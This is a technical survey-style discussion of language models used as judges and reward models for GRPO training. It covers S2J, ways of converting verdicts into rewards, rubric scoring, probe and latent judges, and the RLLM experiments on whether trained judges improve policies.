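Judging a solution takes much of the same knowledge as producing one, but Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that models often fail to use this knowledge when they judge. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the problem is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved the problem correctly itself, but as a judge it criticised the answer of 10 and preferred a solution that arrived at 4.

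Sun and colleagues define the solve-to-judge gap as P(j = 0 | s = 1), the probability that a model judges wrongly given that it can solve the problem. Across three question sets covering knowledge, mathematics and science, the gap for untrained Qwen2.5-7B was 37.3%, compared with 50% for a model that guessed. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, all the models they tested judged with about 95% accuracy, so the main difficulty was finding the right answer while judging rather than comparing answers with it.

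The S2J method requires the judge to write its own solution before evaluating the two answers. The judge earns 0.5 for a correct verdict and another 0.5 for a correct solution. Tasks such as creative writing have no correct solution, so a scalar reward model scores the judge's own answer and the two it is comparing. The judge earns the second 0.5 if its own answer scores above the midpoint between the other two. If those score 6 and 2, for example, the judge's answer needs more than 4. When the scalar model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, only the verdict counts towards the reward.

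This reward adds a score for the solution to a score for the verdict, although Sun and colleagues describe it as linking the two abilities. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three have a correct solution and verdict, two have only a correct verdict, two only a correct solution, and one neither. With basic GRPO, the three fully correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.13, the four partly correct ones get −0.38, and the one with neither gets −1.89. Training therefore penalizes a correct verdict with a wrong solution as much as a wrong verdict with a correct solution.

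The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs with different parts of this reward.

| Training reward | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solve-to-judge gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

Rewarding only the model's solutions made it a worse judge than before training. Adding that reward to the verdict reward improved both accuracy scores and cut the gap by a further 9.3 percentage points. Practice at solving problems seems to help only when the judge also gets feedback on its verdicts.

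S2J raised average accuracy across RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE from 66.9% to 72.7%. The next best judge built on a Qwen2.5-7B model, a version of RM-R1, averaged 71.3%. S2J led only on PPE Correctness, and each of the other three benchmarks had a different leader. S2J also reduced the gap by 16.2 points, compared with 6.6 for another version of RM-R1, but that version started from a better base model. The remaining gaps were 21.1% for S2J and 23.6% for that version of RM-R1.

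### Which subjects to include

Sun and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the combined reward.

| Training data | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solve-to-judge gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 54.7 | 20.9 |
| Mathematics and general knowledge | 63.1 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics, general knowledge and human preferences | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

Training on mathematics alone improved accuracy on PPE Correctness but lowered accuracy on the human votes in PPE Preference by 5.7 points compared with the untrained model. Adding human preference data reversed that loss and further improved accuracy on PPE Correctness. The training set may have become larger as well as more varied, so some of the improvement could come from having more examples.

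The table also shows that the gap is a poor substitute for accuracy. The judge trained on mathematics scores almost the same on PPE Correctness as the verdict-only judge in the previous table (62.8 and 62.5), but its gap is 9.5 points smaller. This may be partly because PPE Correctness includes code and instruction following, while the gap covers only knowledge, mathematics and science.

Xu and colleagues also found that TIR-Judge transferred poorly to other subjects when they trained it only on chat or only on reasoning. They attribute this largely to too few prompts that called for code. In one test case, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 Os in one answer and 60 in the other, found lower-case text in the answer with 60, and correctly chose the one with 58. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20 by reading,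 and chose the wrong answer. But a judge trained on the same data without code did slightly better than TIR-Judge on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench.

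## Turning verdicts into rewards for another model

To train a policy with GRPO, a developer samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and runs the judge on them. The developer then converts the judge's verdicts into one number per answer. GRPO rescales these numbers within the group, so only the order of the answers and the relative gaps between them affect the update. Conversion methods differ in how finely they separate the answers and how often the judge has to run.

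### Scoring each answer alone

The simplest method uses a pointwise judge's score for each answer directly as its reward, r_i = s_i. However, a judge that scores in whole numbers often gives several answers the same score. In their experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, Liu and colleagues used the judge's probability for each possible score instead of the single score it wrote:

$$r_i = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\, p_i(x)$$

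Here p_i(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to score x for answer i, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 7 is the most likely score for two answers, at 60% each. The judge puts 30% on 8 and 10% on 6 for the first answer, and 10% on 8 and 30% on 6 for the second. The rewards are then 7.2 and 6.8. Computing them requires no extra calls to the judge.

With a reasoning judge, these probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written. If that reasoning ends in a score of 7, almost all the probability may be on 7, even if another run would have ended in a 5. Averaging several runs would also capture this uncertainty, but would take more compute.

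### Comparing answers within the group

A pairwise judge names a winner, so the program has to combine several verdicts into a reward. Liu and colleagues use an answer's average win rate against the others in its group of G:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[J(y_i, y_j) = y_i\big]$$

where J(y_i, y_j) is the answer that the judge prefers. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7 ≈ 0.71. If every pair has one winner, the rewards always average 0.5. (The paper gives the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean.) The average reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, and the researchers tracked progress by comparing its answers with GPT-4o's.

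Win rates also don't measure how far apart the answers are in quality. If the judge ranks eight answers consistently, they win 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 comparisons, and their advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps. Eight nearly identical answers therefore produce as strong an update as eight very different ones.

Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, keep some of this information by having the pairwise judge score both answers from 0 to 10. An answer's reward is its average score over all its comparisons, in both orders:

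$$r_i = \frac{1}{2(n-1)} \sum_{j \neq i} \big[s_i(y_i, y_j) + s_i(y_j, y_i)\big]$$

where n is the number of answers and s_i(a, b) is the score of answer i when the judge sees a before b.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders protects against position bias. Suppose a judge always prefers the first answer, and the program always shows lower-numbered answers first. Answer 1 then wins all seven of its comparisons and answer 8 wins none, whatever their quality. With both orders, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the group has no effect on the policy.

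A cheaper version picks one answer at random as a pivot, y_p, and compares the others only with it:

$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s_i(y_i, y_p) + s_i(y_p, y_i)\big] \quad \text{for } i \neq p$$

The pivot's own reward is its average score over all comparisons. This method depends heavily on the choice of pivot. If the pivot is much worse than the other seven answers, all seven may get similar high scores, and the judge never compares them with each other.

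### Adding up a rubric

With a rubric of K criteria, the program has to combine K verdicts into one reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{1}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where z_k is the verdict on criterion k and w_k is its weight. A negative weight marks a fault. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for plain language, and take away 2 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that gives the right advice in plain language but also recommends a drug earns (5 + 2 − 2)/10 = 0.5.

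Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reword each fault as something to avoid and make all the weights positive. The same answer then earns (5 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.58. For this rubric, the new reward is always (10r + 2)/12. GRPO cancels any such scaling and shift, so both formulas give the same advantages.

### Counting the judge's calls

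The table gives the number of calls for one group of eight answers. The rubric rows assume 7.5 criteria, roughly the average in Xie and colleagues' sample from RaR-Science, a set of science questions, each with a rubric.

| Method | Calls for n answers | Calls for eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise score or expected score | n | 8 |
| Pivot, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 14 |
| All pairs, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 |
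| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 |
| Rubric, one criterion per call | nK | about 60 |
| Rubric, all criteria in one call | n | 8 |

Calls to a judge also differ in length. A pairwise judge reads two answers per call, while a judge with a single criterion may write only a sentence or two.

Liu and colleagues found that training a policy took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. Even their pointwise reasoning judges used 32 processors, as many as the policy training itself, and 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours. The same number of steps with a pairwise judge would take about a month, and the researchers kept their pairwise experiments small.

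Whitehouse and colleagues tested whether more comparisons lead to a better policy, using an untrained judge with 1.7 billion parameters. They evaluated the policy on the hard prompts of ArenaHard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compares its answers with a baseline model's. The policy's win rate was 5.3% with pointwise scores, 6.3% with a pivot, 8.5% with all pairs and 10.1% when the judge saw three answers at a time. On creative writing, groups of three did slightly worse than pairs.

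### Why ties waste training signal

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, and the six equal answers form 15 of them, so 54% of pairs are tied. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.263, which gives these advantages:

- +0.47 for each of the six answers at 0.8
- −0.28 for the answer at 0.6
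- −2.56 for the answer at 0

The policy mostly learns to avoid the worst answer. If one of the six tied answers is clearly better than the other five, the update doesn't favour it. If all eight answers tie, the compute used to write and judge them is wasted.

True/false verdicts often give different answers the same reward. With five equally weighted criteria, only six rewards are possible, and a policy's answers to the same prompt tend to meet the same criteria. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 can separate an answer that barely explains a mechanism from one that explains it well, though a true/false judge might mark the criterion "true" for both.

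Removing ties doesn't always add useful information, because GRPO also amplifies meaningless differences, such as the one between expected scores of 7.00 and 7.02. Some ties are correct because the answers are equally good.

### Ratings, critiques and batches

Zhang and colleagues tested how three choices about the judge's output affect a policy. The judge could give true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10, write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and evaluate one criterion per call or all criteria at once. They started with one true/false verdict per call, with the critique first.

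Two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, were trained with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, followed a prompt and had no reinforcement learning for judging. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject. With two policies, two judges and four test sets, there are 16 comparisons for each choice.

| Result | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge | Total |
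| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings beat true/false verdicts | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before critique did best of the three formats | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| One criterion per call beat all together | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 16 |

(The second row includes two ties for first place.)

The evidence that ratings work better overall is weak. If each comparison were a coin toss, ratings would win at least 10 of 16 about 23% of the time, and many of the differences are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The results with gpt-oss-20b are more convincing. The clearest difference was on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, where the Qwen3 policy scored 0.589 after training with ratings and 0.557 after training with true/false verdicts.

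More accurate judging doesn't explain the better policies, however. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy against the majority vote of gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Switching to ratings made gpt-oss-20b less accurate in all four settings, although the policies trained with it usually improved. The switch made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four settings, but the policies trained with it did worse in five of eight comparisons. Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and repeated calls agreed more often in seven. A judge that makes slightly more errors can therefore be more useful if it separates more answers, at least for these small policies and model graders.

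The advantage of putting the verdict before the critique is harder to attribute to chance, since that format was compared with two others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. No format was clearly better for the larger judge. It is a reasoning model, and such models normally reason before their visible output, so the position of the critique may matter less.

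This explanation doesn't account for why verdict-before-critique also beat the format with no critique, in 12 of 16 comparisons with one tie. Language models generate text from left to right, so a critique can't change a verdict that comes before it. Either the instruction to explain the verdict changes how the judge decides, or the difference is partly chance. If the instruction helps, a developer could keep it in the prompt and stop the judge after the verdict, which would save the compute needed to generate the critique.

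Putting all the criteria in one call made judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. In all eight, it increased the share of groups in which every answer tied. The smaller judge also marked more criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the rubric. The effect on the policies was fairly small. Rubrics had about 7.5 criteria on average, so one call replaces seven or eight, which may be worth that loss, particularly with a stronger judge.

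Zhang and colleagues also used judges to improve answers without further training. They had gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B pick the best of several answers from a fixed policy. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. One round of revision with the judge's feedback improved the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Having the judge select partial answers for the policy to continue was less reliable. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.5 to 54.8 on RaR-Science, below the 55.1 it scored when it answered directly.

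### Reading the verdict from inside the model

Xie and colleagues tried to make rubric judging cheaper by not having the judge write anything. Their probe judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion. A small classifier, the probe, then takes the model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and predicts whether the answer meets the criterion:

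$$p_j = \sigma(u \cdot h_j + b), \qquad r = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\, p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here h_j is the hidden state at the last token for criterion j. Training sets only u and b, leaving the language model unchanged. The training labels were 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43. The probabilities go directly into the reward, so exact ties are rare.

On a fixed set of RaR-Science answers, a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a Macro-F1 of 0.835 against GPT-4o's labels. The model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdict and 0.449 when the researchers compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Part of this gap comes from the probe's training on GPT-4o's labels, since the model's written verdicts scored 0.708 after supervised fine-tuning on the same labels.

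The researchers then used different judges to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. GPT-4o graded the results on RaR-Science.

| Judge used for the reward | Policy's score |
| --- | --- |
| None (policy before training) | 0.232 |
| Probe on a 0.6B model | 0.562 |
| Probe on a 1.7B model | 0.643 |
| Probe on a 4B model | 0.588 |
| Probe on an 8B model | 0.506 |
| 8B model that writes its verdict | 0.594 |

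The policy trained with the 1.7B probe scored 0.643, higher than the 0.594 of the policy trained with the 8B generative judge. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with the generative judge. The whole run was only 1.26 times faster with the probe, because those hours are summed across parallel work and the policy also needs time to write answers and update. The generative judge has almost five times as many parameters as the probe, which probably explains much of the difference in judging time.

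The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the policies, while the 8B judge wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels. A fine-tuned 8B judge would have made the comparison fairer. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained using the 8B judge.

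The larger probes were more accurate on the fixed answers but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave many answers rewards near the limit, which left little variation within each group. Since GRPO rescales small differences, the harm probably came from noise making up more of the remaining variation. Some of the differences between probes may also be due to chance in training.

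A probe is also less flexible than a judge that follows instructions. On answers from two other language model families, the 1.7B probe's Macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Like other fixed judges, the probe may need new labels as the policy changes.

### When written reasoning is worth its cost

To measure the benefit of longer reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths written by gpt-oss-120b. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the judge's scores and gpt-oss-120b's, multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

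| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The first increase in reasoning length, almost fivefold, added 6.1 points, and the second added 3.3. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples. Pointwise judging of a group of eight answers takes about 350 tokens of reasoning with low effort and about 7,900 with high effort. If each pairwise comparison took as much reasoning as one high-effort pointwise judgement, judging all pairs in both orders would take about 55,000 tokens.

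Supervised training on the reference judge's scores raised the agreement score of a 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote only a score from 41.7 to 87.8. Training therefore mattered much more than reasoning for agreement on a fixed set of answers, and a larger judge without reasoning came close to a smaller one with it. But these agreement scores don't predict the results of training a policy against the judge for a long time, where Liu and colleagues found large differences between reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

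The case for reasoning is strongest when the judge has to work something out, such as the answer to a mathematics problem before it checks two solutions. The case is weaker for a simple criterion, such as whether an answer mentions a side effect, because the judge can often decide this directly from the text. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that weak judges may even do worse if they explain first.

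Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, try to keep the reasoning but make it shorter. An ordinary judge chooses one token at each step and feeds back its embedding, the list of numbers that represents that token. Their judge, LatentGRM, instead feeds back a weighted average of the embeddings of the most likely tokens:

$$z_i = \sum_{v \in S_i} \alpha_{i,v}\, E[v]$$

where S_i is the set of most likely tokens at step i, E[v] is the embedding of token v, and the weights α add up to 1. One such step can stand for several words of reasoning.

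Training uses distillation, without reinforcement learning, and starts from written evaluations that go through a rubric. A program splits each evaluation into pieces of about eight tokens, at the end of a sentence or clause where possible, and an encoder turns each piece into one mixture. A second model learns to continue the evaluation from these mixtures, then to produce the mixtures itself and name the better answer.

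The researchers compared LatentGRM with a judge that had the same 8-billion-parameter base model and training data but wrote out its evaluations. On RewardBench's hard chat prompts, LatentGRM's evaluations averaged 64 steps, compared with 582 tokens for the other judge, and five votes on every pair took 96 seconds instead of 590. Across four test sets, LatentGRM was 6.1 to 7.0 times faster.

With five votes, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% accuracy on eight test sets, compared with 68.1% for the written judge. The whole lead comes from Focus, a part of RewardBench 2, where LatentGRM scored 87.5% and the written judge 81.1%. Both averaged 66.3% on the other seven test sets. Five latent verdicts take about as long as one written verdict, and a single written verdict averaged only 65.0%.

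Developers can't read these steps as they would a written critique. To test whether the steps still depend on the rubric, Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion so that it favoured a particular answer, then copied the resulting steps into a prompt with the original rubric. The odds of choosing that answer rose by a factor of about 16, so the steps carry information about the criterion. A separate model also translated steps back into text, recovering almost all the verdicts on individual criteria. But the encoder had made those steps from written evaluations, and they may be easier to translate than the steps LatentGRM produces by itself. The main experiments also don't use LatentGRM to train a policy, so they can't show whether its speed would come with a reward that is easier to exploit.

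## Whether the trained judge improves another model

More accurate verdicts are useful as rewards only if they lead to better policies. Many papers on judges never train a policy, and others compare the trained policy only with its starting point. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), for example, uses a judge trained with reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy during GRPO training, and the policy's scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult questions, rise steadily. The judge's rewards were therefore useful, but measuring how much of the benefit came from training the judge would require training a second copy of the policy in the same way with the untrained judge.

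*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in experiments called RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model).

### A large judge and a small policy

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. The judge was Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with almost 19 times as many parameters.

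The researchers trained the judge on mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, such as matrices or piecewise functions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, and gpt-oss-120b labelled each one correct or incorrect. The researchers then balanced the two labels, which left 18,774 examples. The judge read one answer at a time, reasoned about it and gave it a 1 or a 0. It earned a reward of 1 if this score matched the label.

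Aggarwal and colleagues then trained the policy with GRPO on 3,000 problems of the same kind, sampling eight answers per problem and using the judge's score as the reward. The judge saw no reference answers at this stage. They tested the policy on five mathematics contests with numerical answers, scored against answer keys, and on physics problems, where OpenAI's o3 graded the final answers as correct or incorrect.

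| Source of the reward | Parameters | Average of five contests | Physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before training) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene, scalar | 8B | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 8B | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath, scalar | 7B | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1, untrained judge | 8B | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3, untrained judge | 1.7B | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3, untrained judge | 32B | 41.9 | 16.5 |
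| gpt-oss-120b, untrained judge | 120B | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3, trained judge | 32B | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The trained judge raised the policy's contest average by 8.2 points, but about 81% of that gain didn't require training the judge. The policy gained 3.6 points with an untrained copy of itself as judge. Replacing that copy with the untrained 32-billion-parameter model added 3.0 points, and training the larger judge added the last 1.5.

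Even the 1.5 points are uncertain, because they come mostly from one contest.

| Contest | Untrained 32B judge | Trained 32B judge | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 54.4 | 57.9 | +3.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.5 | 44.2 | +0.6 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 53.8 | 54.2 | +0.4 |
| HMMT 2024 | 26.7 | 33.3 | +6.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 31.0 | 27.5 | −3.5 |

Without HMMT 2024, the average gain from training the judge falls to 0.3 points. The scores on that contest also look odd. Each is supposed to be an average over 16 attempts at every problem, but 23.3, 26.7, 30.0 and 33.3 recur across the paper's results. These scores correspond to solving 7, 8, 9 and 10 of 30 problems, and an average over 16 attempts would usually fall between them. If the scores come from a single attempt, the 6.6-point difference is two problems.

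Training the judge also raised the policy's average in a second pair of runs, from 41.2 to 43.2, when the judge could see reference answers. HMMT 2024 again had the largest gain, at 6.7 points, and the other four contests gained 0.9 on average. On physics, the trained judge led the untrained one by 2.3 points without reference answers and by 1.0 with them. Training the judge probably helps a little, but the evidence for using a large judge is much stronger.

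Aggarwal and colleagues also conclude that judges that reason are better reward models than scalar ones. Their table supports this for the Qwen3 judges and gpt-oss-120b. But the untrained Llama judge did slightly worse than Skywork's scalar model, a Llama model of the same size, so writing out reasoning was not enough by itself. The Qwen3 models are much better at mathematics, which may explain most of their advantage. A fairer comparison would use a scalar model based on Qwen3-32B and trained on the same 18,774 labels.

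The trained judge also produced a better policy than gpt-oss-120b did, even though gpt-oss-120b had labelled its training data. One possible reason is that these labels were more accurate than the verdicts gpt-oss-120b gives during policy training. This could happen if gpt-oss-120b was able to compare each answer with a reference solution when labelling but not when judging.

### Judge size

The researchers repeated the procedure with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, so that the policy and the judge started as the same model. Whitehouse and colleagues, in their separate account of RLLM, report that training raised this judge's accuracy on held-out answers from the policy only from 56.6% to 56.9%. The 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 70.3% to 81.1%. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the answers are correct.

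Policies trained with the small judge followed the same pattern. Their contest average was 38.8 with the untrained judge and 37.8 with the trained one. On physics, the score fell from 17.8 to 15.1, slightly below the policy's score before any training.

Training on these labels improved a large judge and left a small one unchanged. This result doesn't establish the broader conclusion by Aggarwal and colleagues that RLLM needs a gap in ability between the policy and the judge. The policy gained 3.6 points with an untrained copy of itself as the judge, so it didn't need a gap to improve. It is also unclear whether the gap matters or only the judge's own ability, because every policy in this comparison had 1.7 billion parameters and a larger gap always meant a stronger judge. Using one judge to train policies of several sizes would separate the two explanations.

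It may seem strange that a judge with 57% accuracy can teach anything. Let t be the share of correct answers to which the judge gives a 1, and f the share of incorrect answers to which it gives a 1. If half the answers are correct, its accuracy is

$$a = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t - f = 2a - 1$$

The quantity t − f is the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers. It is 0.13 for the untrained small judge, 0.41 for the untrained large judge and 0.62 for the trained large judge. Even the small judge therefore moves the policy towards correct answers on average, as long as its mistakes are fairly random. If the judge consistently accepts the same faulty method, the policy will learn that method.

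### Answers from the policy and from other models

The RLLM judge was trained on answers from the policy it would later reward. To test whether this matters, Aggarwal and colleagues trained two more judges from Qwen3-32B in the same way, one on answers from a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each judge became more accurate on held-out answers from the model whose answers it was trained on. All the judges then rewarded the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

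| Answers used to train the judge | Average of five contests | Average without HMMT 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained judge) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (the policy) | 43.4 | 45.9 |

Training the judge on another model's answers didn't help the policy and may have hurt it slightly. The judge trained on the policy's own answers beat the other two trained judges, and it still leads them by 1.3 points when HMMT 2024 is left out, but its lead over the untrained judge then almost disappears. The table is therefore stronger evidence that training a judge on another model's answers can be wasted effort than that training it on the policy's own answers brings a large gain.

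Aggarwal and colleagues explain this by a failure to generalise. A small model makes different mistakes from a larger one, and a judge that has learned to spot one model's slips may miss the other's. This matters for general-purpose judges such as J1, which learn from fixed collections of answers and then have to judge whatever policy a developer chooses. (Those collections are more varied than answers from a single model, which may reduce the problem.)

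Even the judge trained on the policy's answers learned only from answers by the starting version of the policy. It then stayed fixed for up to 1,000 training steps while the policy changed. Updating the judge during the policy's training, as *DeepSeekMath* did with its scalar reward model, requires new labels each time.

Another approach keeps the judge up to date by using one model as both judge and policy. *SPARK* (2025) describes a method in which better verdicts improve the policy, and the policy's better answers then help train the judge. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model trained this way gained an average of 9.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, 12.1% on two reward-model benchmarks and 1.5% on eight general ones.

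*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model that acts as both policy and judge with a policy that had a separate generative reward model, both based on Qwen2.5-7B. The combined model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and did 36% better in relative terms than the other policy on AIME problems. As a judge, it scored 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for the separate reward model.

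These results seem to conflict with RLLM, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from learning to judge its own answers. The models in *SPARK* and *URPO* are larger and learn both tasks at once, and either difference could explain the conflict. Also, RewardBench mostly contains answers from other models, so a higher score on it doesn't show that a model has become better at finding its own mistakes.

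### When extra accuracy stops helping

The judges in RLLM became much more accurate when they could see a reference answer. This gives seven judges whose accuracy and effect on the same policy are both known.

| Judge | Sees a reference answer | Judge's accuracy | Policy's contest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | No | 56.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | No | 56.9 | 37.8 |
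| Qwen3-32B, untrained | No | 70.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | No | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | Yes | 70.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | Yes | 87.1 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Yes | 92.4 | 43.2 |

The two judges with accuracy below 60% produced the weakest policies. Above 70%, higher accuracy did not reliably produce a better policy. A judge with 87.1% accuracy produced a slightly worse policy than one with 70.3%, and the most accurate judge's policy was no better than that of a judge with 81.1% accuracy.

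One reason, according to Whitehouse and colleagues, is that even a perfect judge provides no training signal for GRPO when the policy's answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong. This will happen often with a small policy and hard problems. The researchers recommend testing judges by training policies with them as well as by measuring accuracy.

The researchers used 100 held-out examples to choose which version of each trained judge to keep. If they also measured the reported accuracies on those examples, the trained judges' accuracies are probably a little too high.

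### A trained judge compared with an answer-checking program

The strongest practical argument for RLLM is that it works on problems without an answer key. Aggarwal and colleagues compared it with Math-Verify, a program that checks final answers against a key, using two sets of 3,000 problems. Math-Verify can check the answers in one set but can't reliably check those in the other.

| Source of the reward | Uses an answer key | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
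| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Math-Verify | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained 32B judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Trained 32B judge | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

Math-Verify gave almost no benefit on the hard-to-check problems, where the untrained policy's average was 35.2. The program often fails to recognise that two different expressions are equal. In a separate test of 168 cases where Math-Verify and o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, human labels matched o3's verdict in 94%.

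The trained judge did better than the program even on the easy-to-check problems, and an answer key made almost no difference to its results. A judge evaluates the whole solution, so it can mark down an answer that reaches the right number through a faulty step.

The judge had already learned from thousands of labelled solutions and has far more mathematical knowledge than the policy, so this isn't quite a comparison between training with answers and training without them. Some of the judge's knowledge reaches the policy through the rewards, whereas Math-Verify only checks whether answers match. This difference matters for a developer who wants to improve the strongest model available, since there may be no better judge to learn from, but not for one who already has a strong model and lacks answer keys.

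The researchers report similar advantages over scalar models and rule checks when training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and OctoThinker, a Llama-based model of the same size. Training each 32-billion-parameter judge took 128 high-end processors, twice as many as the policy runs used.

### Open-ended chat

RLLM's chat experiments can't show whether training a judge helps on open-ended tasks, because their judge was an untrained copy of the policy, Qwen3-1.7B. It compared pairs of answers to 1,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-4o scored the finished policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4.1 scored them on ArenaHard 2.0. The scores are win rates against a baseline model, corrected for length on AlpacaEval.

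| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard 2.0, hard prompts | ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before training) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene, scalar | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained judge | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Meta's summary of the work, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, describes RLLM as consistently better than scalar reward models and rule checks. On creative writing, however, the policy trained with Athene scored within the margin of error of the one trained with RLLM. The untrained judge has a real lead on hard prompts.

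Aggarwal and colleagues expect training the judge to bring further gains on chat, but they leave testing this to future work. No people compared the chat policies, so the win rates measure only how GPT models judged the answers.

### One set of criteria for every answer

In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Wen and colleagues on the gap between judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in training, and suggest two causes. First, most judges compare pairs of answers, which is slow when GRPO samples whole groups. Second, judges that write their own criteria usually do so after reading an answer, so they may hold two answers to the same question to different standards.

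Suppose a user asks for a short poem about autumn, and the judge scores two poems separately. It gives the first an 8, using imagery as the main criterion, and the second a 7, using brevity. The difference may come from the criteria rather than the poems, but GRPO will still favour the first poem.

To address this, they have the judge write its criteria from the question alone and then apply the same list to each answer separately. They first tried this with Qwen3-Max, without any training.

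| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | No written criteria | New criteria for each answer | Shared criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
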